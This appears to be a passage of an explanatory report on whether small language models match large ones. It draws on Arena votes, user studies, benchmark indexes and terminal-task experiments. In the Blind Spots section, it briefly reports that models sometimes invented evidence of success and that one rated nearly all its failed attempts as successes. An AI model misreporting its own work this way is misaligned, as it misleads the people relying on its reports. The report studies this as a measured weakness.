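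Fradkin and colleagues call the 0.12 descriptive and warn against reading it as a causal effect. Models with high benchmark scores also differ in ways that are missing from the data, such as how much post-training they received for conversation, so raising a model's score by ten points would not necessarily win it any votes. The figure also does not predict the result for two particular models ten points apart, because each model's fixed effect includes a part that the index does not explain. The index measures tested capability, which parameter count only partly determines.

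Accuracy had the largest effect of any factor in the study, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. An answer with a perfect accuracy score beats one with a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer that is longer by one standard deviation, or roughly three times as many words judging by the range of lengths in the data, beats the shorter one more often than that. Errors by the automatic judge would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

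The accuracy scores help explain why weaker models win so many votes. More than half of the answers scored 9 or 10, so voters often had two good answers to choose from. Models with higher benchmark scores were more accurate on average, but differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The other 91% was among answers from the same model. On any one prompt, the weaker model therefore has a fair chance of giving the more accurate answer.

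Voters also disagreed about what makes an answer good. An estimated 46% disliked emoji, 42% preferred an answer without a table and 9% preferred shorter answers. About 16% gave no weight to accuracy, though this estimate depends on the study's assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from individual voters changing their minds, because the study treats each vote as coming from a different person.

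Such disagreement among voters narrows the rating gaps between models, so a modest gap on Arena can hide a large one for some users. Suppose half of all voters choose a large model over a small one 80% of the time, and the other half are indifferent. The large model wins 65% of all votes, which gives it a rating lead of 108 points, but its lead among the voters who notice the difference is 241 points.

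To estimate how much taste matters, Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers for each user. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model for the average voter. Given both the prompt and the user's tastes, the service would choose Gemini only 29% of the time, and its choices would win 65% of comparisons with Gemini's answers. The chosen answers came from models that averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with Gemini's 70. Some of this gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, since picking the best of ten Gemini answers won 61%. The simulation involved no new votes and no small open-weight models, so it supports only the general point that a less capable model can suit a particular user better.

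### Private testing and unequal data

A developer can also raise a model's rating by choosing which version to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under code names. In early 2025 they counted 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they say this experience prompted the study.

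Publishing only the highest score produces an upward bias even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating contains some luck:

E[ max(R₁, …, R_N) ] > E[ R_k ]

Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck on Arena ratings by submitting two identical copies of the 8B model Aya Vision. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the 32B Aya Vision, which had looked about equally good in internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

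Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the scores do not conflict. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who is allowed to publish the better of two noisy scores gains from the noise whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses simulations to estimate it, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these simulations assume an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this falls to zero as new votes arrive.

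A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. Granite 4.1 8B's margin of error of 10 points from 4,134 votes implies a standard deviation of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 13 points, above the average. For the best of 20 to be 50 points above the average, the standard deviation would have to be about 27 points, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the versions.

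New votes do not remove a real difference between versions. Arena considers this a benefit because private testing then helps developers find their best model. But a version chosen because Arena's voters prefer it may have no advantage elsewhere. Meta took this practice furthest with Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was customised to optimise for human preference. Arena then added Meta's publicly released version, which ranked 260th in November 2026 with 1,327 points.

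This selection affects comparisons between small and large models most when the two come from different companies. Singh and colleagues saw only one private test of a Gemma 3 model, so there is little sign that testing inflated that family's ratings in particular. Their data end before Gemma 4. Arena says every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, counting vision models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

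Singh and colleagues also criticize how Arena's data is divided among developers. A developer that runs its own model can see the visitor's prompt each time the model appears on Arena. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models whose training data and code are also public received 8.9%. Arena objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open, because the study's two groups add up to 38.6%.

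Part of the imbalance is deliberate, because Arena shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Fewer appearances make a rating less certain, though some open models have plenty of votes. By November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Instruct had nearly 98,000 votes and a margin of error of 3 points, while Gemma 4 31B had about 6,100 votes and a margin of 7.

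Arena prompts can also be useful for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. This objection is reasonable, because Gemma-2-9B SimPO gained 18 percentage points on Arena-Hard but is only 14 rating points ahead of plain Gemma-2-9B in Arena's late-2026 ratings. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can make a model score much higher on Arena-style prompts without making it larger or much more capable.

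Arena also stops showing older models, and it does this more often to open models than to proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from the comparisons, although Arena had officially retired only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open. Arena has since said it will mark retired models clearly.

Comparisons across time, such as the one between Gemma 3 4B and the first GPT-4, are weaker because Arena retires models. Neither of these two gained many votes between February and November 2026, so Arena was no longer testing them. When two models were seldom or never compared directly, their relative ratings depend on chains of shared opponents. This works if the opponents link them well and visitors keep asking similar things. If prompts became harder after Arena retired GPT-4, for example, later models were rated on different prompts. Such a change could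 explain Gemma 3 4B's lead over GPT-4, which is only 15 points. It is much less likely to explain the 125-point gap between the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released together.

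## Studies in which people used small and large models

Most Arena votes are based on a quick look at two answers to one question. Several recent studies instead tested models of different sizes in specific settings, such as asking about a course, searching a long manual or chatting with a robot. These studies involve far fewer people than Arena, and some report little or no difference between small and large models.

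### Students who rated three models equally

In *SCRIBE*, Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 students online and asked them to imagine taking three difficult courses. Each student read a progress report for each course and asked a chatbot three to five questions about it. The chatbot used a different model for each course: Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, or an 8B model that the researchers had tuned for this task. The models could use tools such as a grade calculator and a search of the course textbook.

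After each conversation, the students rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, usefulness, clear advice on what to do, coverage and conciseness. The researchers found no significant difference between the models on any of the five (p-values from 0.54 to 0.94). At the end, the students saw their three conversations side by side and picked a favourite. GPT-4o received 51 of the 108 votes (47.2%), and the rest split evenly between the other two models. If the students had chosen at random, each model would have received about 36 votes, and a result as high as GPT-4o's would occur less than 1% of the time.

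The 8B model did as well as the 70B model on both measures, with about 28 votes each. However, only the 8B model was specially trained, on about 7,000 questions for which GPT-4o had written the reasoning, tool calls and answers. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

The students also did not rate correctness, and they might have struggled to judge it, like the crowd workers who overlooked factual errors in 2023. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 judged answers to 192 questions about a course that was missing from the training data. The odds of a correct answer from the tuned 8B models were 0.39 times those of the 70B model. For example, if the 70B model were right 90% of the time, the 8B models would be right about 78%. On courses that the training data did cover, the difference in correctness was not significant.

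### What a study of 20 or 108 people can miss

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone has less than a 5% probability of producing one at least as large. A result that is not significant is compatible with no difference, but it may be just as compatible with a difference that matters, especially if few people took part.

A study's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. If everyone rates both models, the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

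δ = 2.8 × s / √n

n is the number of people, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two ratings. The 2.8 is 1.96 (for the 5% threshold) plus 0.84 (for 80% power). The table shows what a study could detect if s is 1 point on a five-point scale, and what it could detect if each person instead chose between the two models once.

| People | Detectable difference in ratings | Votes needed for a significant result | Detectable win rate |
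|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 points | 15 | 80% |
| 108 | 0.27 points | 65 | 64% |

In the model families on Arena, a model with ten times the parameters would win about 60% to 64% of votes. If the true figure is 62%, a study in which 20 people vote once each has about a one in six chance of finding a significant difference. With 108 people, the chance is about two in three. Small studies would therefore usually find no significant difference, even if a tenfold increase in size helped as much as it does on Arena.

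The analysis by Fawzi and colleagues had less power than their design allowed. Every student rated all three models, but the test treated the 324 sets of ratings as if they came from 324 people. This adds noise, because some students give higher ratings than others whatever the model. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a student's ratings of two models have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.38 points, compared with 0.27 for a test that accounts for each student rating all three models.

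Low statistical power probably doesn't fully explain why the students had a favourite but rated the models about equally. The F statistic averages about 1 when there is no real difference, and here it ranged from 0.06 to 0.62, so the average ratings were even closer together than chance would usually make them. The side-by-side comparison seems to have captured something that the five ratings did not. About a quarter of the students who preferred GPT-4o mentioned its detailed explanations, while almost a third of those who preferred the 8B model praised its conciseness.

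To show that two models are about equally good, researchers need to set a limit in advance, below which a difference would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole range of plausible differences falls within it. Fawzi and colleagues tested only whether the models differed.

### Two minutes with a robot

Low statistical power is a bigger problem in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), a study of robot conversation with 19 participants. Each participant talked to an animated face on a laptop for two minutes with each of three Qwen3-VL models, labelled 4B, 8B and 30B. They rated each conversation on seven-point scales for qualities such as intelligence, understanding and humour, then ranked the three models for enjoyment, naturalness, intelligence and humour. The ratings overlapped heavily, and the participants showed no clear preference for the 30B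 model.

With so few people, the study would probably have detected only a very strong preference. A more capable model also had little chance to stand out, because the instructions were to give friendly, funny replies of under two sentences. Each model always had the same face colour, so a liking for one colour could have hidden or created a difference between models.

The 30B model may have done less computation per token than the 4B model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists only one 30B model, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, and the robot probably used that one. The 4B model uses all its parameters. The response times are consistent with this, as the 30B model took 2.3 seconds per request and the 8B model took 2.7.

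Volf and Frederiksen also looked for links between participants' backgrounds and their rankings. People who used AI more often tended to give the 30B model a lower number when ranking the models by intelligence (correlation −0.62, p = 0.005). Volf and Frederiksen don't say whether 1 or 3 was the best rank. Frequent users considered the 30B model more intelligent than other participants did if 1 was the best, and less intelligent if 3 was. The researchers suggest that experienced users may be better at noticing differences in capability, which fits only if 1 was the best.

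Even with that reading, the link is weak evidence. The study had three background questions, four rankings and three models, which allows 36 correlations. About two of those would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researchers call the result exploratory but do not report how many correlations they checked. With 19 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.23 to −0.84.

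Their earlier pilot study, with 15 people, is even less informative about size. It suggested that people might find Alpaca 7B at least as intelligent as LLaMA 13B, but the larger model was only a base model.

### Users' opinions and users' accuracy

Unlike the results above, those in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) show whether people achieved more with a larger model, as well as what their opinions were. The study asked 112 people without flying experience nine questions about a 406-page flight manual and paid a bonus for correct answers. Participants could read the manual themselves or ask a chatbot, which searched the manual for the five most relevant passages and passed them to a Llama model. Each participant used one of three model sizes and did not know which.

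People with the 8B or 70B model gave significantly more accurate answers than people with the 3B model, but the 8B and 70B groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). People's opinions followed a different pattern from their accuracy.

| Measure | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| Overall opinion score | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| "I can rely on the AI assistant" (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
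| "It was easy to interact with the AI assistant" (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The 3B group made the most mistakes but liked their assistant almost as much as the 70B group did. The 8B group were about as accurate as the 70B group but liked their assistant least. A company that chose between the 3B and 8B models by asking users which they liked would have picked the one that led to more mistakes.

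Froma and colleagues found a significant difference in the overall score (p = 0.018), with the 70B model ahead of the 8B model, although they conclude that the models showed no appreciable differences in perceived usability and satisfaction. The data also do not show that the 3B and 70B models were equally well liked. The reported averages and standard deviations give a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.0 points for the 70B model's lead over the 3B model, and the upper end is close to its 3.3-point lead over the 8B model. The models also come from three different Llama releases, so differences in post-training could explain why people liked the 8B model less than the 3B model.

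The participants' own work helped make up for a smaller model. The assistant did better with a larger model when it was given only the original questions, but participants could rephrase a question, split it into parts, or find a relevant passage themselves and paste it into the chat. The researchers found that this help improved the 3B and 8B models more than the 70B model. Participants used the assistant alone for 66% of the questions and combined it with the manual for another 25%.

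People did not catch every mistake, though. One question was how long a plane takes to turn around, a turn of 180°, at the standard rate. The assistant frequently gave information about a full 360° circle instead, and participants often failed to notice, even when the text mentioned 360°.

### Scores and forced choices in customer service

Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, tested how well models reply to bank customers. They fine-tuned nine small models on about 128,000 examples from artificial conversations in which GPT-4.1 had polished the bank's side. Three human evaluators then read 500 replies from each of five small models and three commercial ones, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on human-likeness, use of context, tone and task appropriateness.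 The table gives the average of all four scores, the score for task appropriateness, and the averages for replies in the middle and at the end of a conversation.

| Model | Overall | Task appropriateness | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.63 | 4.29 | 4.63 | 4.76 |
| Virtuoso-Large (72B) | 4.53 | 4.25 | 4.52 | 4.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.19 | 3.77 | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.15 | 3.72 | 4.10 | 4.62 |
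| Qwen3-4B | 4.07 | 3.58 | 4.03 | 4.53 |
| Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | 4.06 | 3.55 | 4.02 | 4.55 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.71 | 2.26 | 2.79 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.69 | 2.15 | 2.70 | 2.67 |

The best small model scored close to Gemini 2.5 Flash but about half a point below GPT-4.1, even though only the small models had been trained for this task. The gap was widest for task appropriateness, so the small models were better at matching a bank employee's tone than at doing what the customer needed. With 500 replies per model, chance in which replies were sampled matters little. But only three people rated the replies, and they were not seeking help with problems of their own.

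The five small models have similar parameter counts, but their scores differ by almost 1.5 points, about three times the gap between Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that Gemma is less suitable because its design also handles images. The fine-tuning settings, which were the same for every model, may also not have suited Gemma and SmolLM3. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than people, scored the replies, even a 1B Llama model scored higher than both.

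Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-4.1 an average rating of 4.15 and Llama-3.2-3B an average of 3.72. The difference looked much larger when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between the two models' replies to 1,000 customer messages. It saw each pair in both orders, and chose GPT-4.1 both times in 67.0% of cases and Llama both times in 17.9%. In the rest, its choice changed with the order, which counted as a tie.

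Forced choices did not always separate the models more clearly than scores did. The 1B Llama model averaged 2.76, almost a full point below the 3B model, but did nearly as well as the 3B model against GPT-4.1, winning 15.7% of comparisons and losing 68.6%. One Claude model gave the scores and another made the choices, so the disagreement may come from the judges as much as from the methods.

People are likely to notice more differences when they compare answers directly than when they score each one separately. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out that people are less reliable at rating things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. Raters use the scale differently from one another, and the first model they see can affect how they score the next. Coarse scales also produce many ties. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and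 colleagues (2026) tested 30 pairs of answers, and separate scores from 1 to 4 were identical for 60% of the pairs.

In *Audo-Sight* (2026), people testing an assistant for blind and low-vision users gave it and GPT-5 similar ratings when they assessed each separately, but preferred the specialised assistant when they compared the two directly at the end.

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of having crowd workers judge chatbots and found that none was always best. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well for models trained on different data, while choosing between whole conversations worked better for subtle differences that emerged over several turns. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for models with only small differences, such as parameter count alone. Equal ratings are therefore some evidence that size made little difference to the people in a study, if enough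 people took part and the models had the same training.

### Tasks that hide the effect of size

The customer service scores show how much results can depend on which part of a task researchers examine. GPT-4.1 led Llama-3.2-3B by 0.53 points in the middle of conversations, where the model has to keep track of the problem and resolve it. The lead shrank to 0.14 at the end, where many replies only confirm what has been agreed and say goodbye. A study made up mostly of such replies would make a 3B model look almost as good as GPT-4.1. Short social conversations with a robot may hide the effect of size in the same way.

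Hong and colleagues instead collected difficult cases. From the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, they selected 4,900 requests where the user had reacted badly to the original answer, and had other models answer them. No users saw the new answers. A reward model trained on about 17,000 real reactions classified each answer as good or bad. On a separate test with equal numbers of good and bad reactions, it predicted the user's reaction correctly 77% of the time, so its classifications are an imperfect guide to what users would think.

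| Model | Good answers to difficult requests (%) | Good replies to complaints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 9.2 |

Qwen3-8B gave good answers more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, a model of nearly the same size from the previous generation. Qwen3-8B roughly matched GPT-5 mini but was far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models differ in much more than size, so the gaps do not measure the effect of size.

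The difficult requests separated the models better than ordinary benchmark prompts did, because differences between models are harder to see when most answers are good enough. Hong and colleagues used the same reward model to judge nine large models on several sets of prompts. The share of good answers ranged from 77% to 89% on Arena-Hard (12 percentage points) and from 31% to 57% on the difficult requests (26 points).

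A task can also be too hard to distinguish models clearly. The last column of the table covers 500 conversations in which the user had complained and the model had to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 26 large models tested, gave a good reply only 12.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B was less than nine points behind it, but 34 points behind the leader on the difficult requests.

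## Small models on factual knowledge and long tasks

Hong and colleagues found that difficult requests reveal differences between models better than easy requests do. Tests of factual recall and multi-step tasks also show large differences, because a wrong answer gets no credit, even if it is pleasant.

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, developed by the Chinese group OpenBMB, is one of the strongest small models of late 2026. OpenBMB's 2.4B MiniCPM narrowly outscored Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench in 2024. The new model is a mixture of experts that uses 2.77 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. In December 2026, it scored 11 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, more than any other open-weight model that uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which uses nearly eleven times as many parameters per token, scored 6.

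### What the index measures

The leading models score several times as high. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57 to OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives 47 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index.

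| Test | What the model has to do | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 15 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across several apps | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5 |
| FrontierCode | Make changes to open-source software | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 10 |
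| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do the same for scientific research jobs | 15 |
| CritPt, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 15 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 10 |

Five of these tests, which carry 60% of the weight, require a model to work through many steps with software tools. Most of the scoring is based on whether the work is correct. AA-Briefcase also counts which of two documents a language-model judge prefers, so perceived quality has a small effect on the score.

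Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In August, Willison (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 53 points, but Artificial Analysis gave the same model 36 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenBMB's much smaller MiniCPM5-2B scored 15 on version 4.2, but this does not show that it is better than the 15B model. The same caution applies to Gemma 4 E2B's score of 15 from earlier in the year.

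### Points for declining to answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the index's knowledge test to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it does not know. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. A language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports two measures besides the share of correct answers:

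net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

If a model has probability p of being right, answering changes its expected score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model then scores higher on average by declining.

Suppose a small model is given 100 questions. It is fairly confident about 25 and gets 15 of those right. If it guessed at the other 75, it would get 5 right. The table compares three cases: the small model declining those 75 questions, the small model guessing at them, and a large model that has far more factual knowledge but never declines to answer.

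| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, answers everything | 20 | 80 | 0 | −60 | 100% |
| Small, declines when unsure | 15 | 10 | 75 | +5 | 12% |
| Large, answers everything | 45 | 55 | 0 | −10 | 100% |

The small model gains 65 points by declining to answer and overtakes the large one, although the large model gives three times as many correct answers. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A lawyer who would act on the answer may prefer the small model, while someone who can easily check answers may prefer the large one.

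Some very small models do often decline to answer. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest on the current test, behind two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, the lowest of all. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, but a much higher hallucination rate than either small model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so about 12% must be wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. A low hallucination rate is therefore very weak evidence of how much a model knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

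Declining to answer is still useful, but it was rare when the test began in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. But people in the user study of refusals mentioned earlier were less satisfied with a refusal than with an invented answer. Training a small model to please voters may therefore make it perform worse on this test.

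MiniCPM5-15B had a net score of −2, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B at −6 and K2 Horizon MoVA 36B at −11. Artificial Analysis calls knowledge a relative strength of the model, but the net scores alone do not show whether it knows more than the larger models or guesses less.

The knowledge test contributed about half of MiniCPM5's index total of 11. The index gives 10% of its weight to the share of correct answers and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would get 5 points. If MiniCPM5 got 20% of the questions right, its net score of −2 means it got 22% wrong. It would then get 2.0 points for correct answers and 5 × (1 − 22/80) ≈ 3.6 for avoiding wrong ones, or 5.6 in all. Other shares of correct answers with the same net score give between 4.9 and 5.7 points.

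About half of MiniCPM5's index score therefore comes from a knowledge test with 15% of the weight. On the other eight tests it averaged about 6 or 7 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra must have averaged at least 49 on them, even if it got full marks on the knowledge test. The relative gap between the two models is wider on these eight tests than in their overall scores of 11 and 57.

### Small models at the command line

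*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) examines why small models do worse on long tasks. It uses 100 tasks from TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the test in the index. In each task, a model receives a job such as configuring a server or repairing a program, types a command, reads the output and decides what to type next. An automatic test then checks the result.

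The comparison covered three open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B is a general model from Alibaba, and Tmax-9B is the same model after further training on terminal tasks. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token. Each model attempted every task 32 times.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success per attempt (%) | 21.6 | 31.5 | 62.3 |
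| TBLite: success per attempt (%) | 42.0 | 55.1 | 72.8 |
| TBLite: tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) | 85.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| TBLite: success when picking from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts (%) | 54.2 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| TBLite: predicted minus actual success (points) | 38 | 22 | 13 |

On the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Tmax-9B and three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B. The gap depends on the harness, the program that passes commands and output between the model and the computer. In a separate comparison of four harnesses on TBLite, GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B ranged from 18 to 37 points. The lead was largest with a harness that requires the model to send keystrokes to a live screen in a strict format, which small models handled poorly. GLM-5.2 scored 79.7% in that comparison with the harness used for the main results, so the 72.8% in the table may be a little low.

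The researchers had GPT-5 sort a sample of failed attempts by type of mistake. Three types were among the most common for every model: repeating a failed step unchanged, breaking an explicit instruction in the task, and weak verification, in which the model tests its work but misses the properties that matter, or even invents evidence of success. All three were more frequent in the small models' failures than in GLM-5.2's.

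The models were also weak at verifying finished work. Each model read the records of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at a task and chose the one it judged most likely to have succeeded. On TBLite, choosing at random would give a success rate of 42.0%, and a perfect judge would reach 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B achieved 28% of that possible improvement, Tmax-9B 31% and GLM-5.2 53%. GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of attempts by the other two models, though its lead over Tmax-9B shrank to between 5 and 8 percentage points on the harder tasks. The judges could only read the records, so the experiment does not show how well they would do if they could run their own tests.

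In one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of the attempts as successes. GLM-5.2 picked out the one that worked.

The small models were also poor at predicting their own success from the task description. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance and then failed all 32 times. The study summarises such predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than if they had predicted 50% every time.

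A small model often fails to identify which jobs are hard, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to handle the easy ones and pass the rest to a larger model. The low hallucination rate of LFM3-1.7B suggests that developers can train even a tiny model to decline factual questions it can't answer. Judging whether a long job will succeed may be harder, because the model has to predict problems that will come up along the way.

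### How small errors add up over many steps

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has n steps, every step must be right, and the model makes an uncorrected mistake at each step with probability e. The chance of finishing successfully is:

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
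| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 1% |

If one model has a 1% error rate per step and another has 2%, a person comparing a single step from each would almost always see two correct steps. Over 100 steps, however, the first model finishes nearly three times as often as the second. Some tests in the index allow 500 steps or more, and a model needs an error rate of 0.1% to complete 500 steps 61% of the time.

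The formula can also be used to calculate the error rate per step from the success rate. If every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 took 50 steps, GLM-5.2's success rate of 62.3% would correspond to an error rate of 0.9% per step, and Tmax-9B's 31.5% to 2.3%. A difference of less than one and a half percentage points per step would halve the success rate. This helps explain how a small model can look nearly as good as a large one in a short conversation but do far worse as an agent.

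Models can do better on real tasks than the formula predicts because they can notice and repair mistakes. With a 2% error rate and 50 steps, a model that never notices its mistakes succeeds 36% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of them, the effective error rate falls to 1% and it succeeds 61% of the time. If it catches and fixes four fifths, it succeeds 82% of the time. The small models' weakness at checking their work therefore matters more as tasks get longer.

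Random slips can't be the whole explanation, though. If Tmax-9B had a 31.5% chance of solving each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, it would almost certainly solve every one at least once in 32 attempts, but it solved only 61.8% of them. On the remaining tasks it probably lacked some knowledge or skill, or made the same mistake every time, and more attempts would help little.

### The best open-weight models are very large

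*Blind Spots* used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, as its large model. News reports that open models have nearly caught up with proprietary ones are usually about large models like this one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

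Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with a different index, which Artificial Analysis maintains for comparisons over time. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

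These lags measure how long open models took to match an earlier proprietary model, not what they need to run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as significantly larger than other open models, but the others are also very large. The table compares several of them with MiniCPM5.

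| Open-weight model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2,400 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | 40 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 | 2.77 |

At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 5,600 gigabytes and MiniCPM5 about 30. A well-equipped home computer can hold MiniCPM5. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of specialised machines, so most of its users will run it through a company's servers, as they would a proprietary model.

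Among current models, scores differ far more by size than by whether the model is open. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model, is 10 index points behind the proprietary GPT-6 Astra, while MiniCPM5, a small open model, is 36 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Newer proprietary models probably score higher than GPT-6 Astra, but one would have to reach 83 to lead Kimi K3.1 Pro by 36 points. The models also differ in training, so parameter count does not account for all of the 36-point gap.

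Even the largest open models have trailed closed models on hard questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the top three open models, each with at least a trillion parameters, scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%.

### Where a small model can still win

A medium-sized model can sometimes score close to much larger ones on a broad index. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The index has since moved to harder tests, and DeepSeek's score fell by 17 points in one revision, so the models' scores may no longer be this close.

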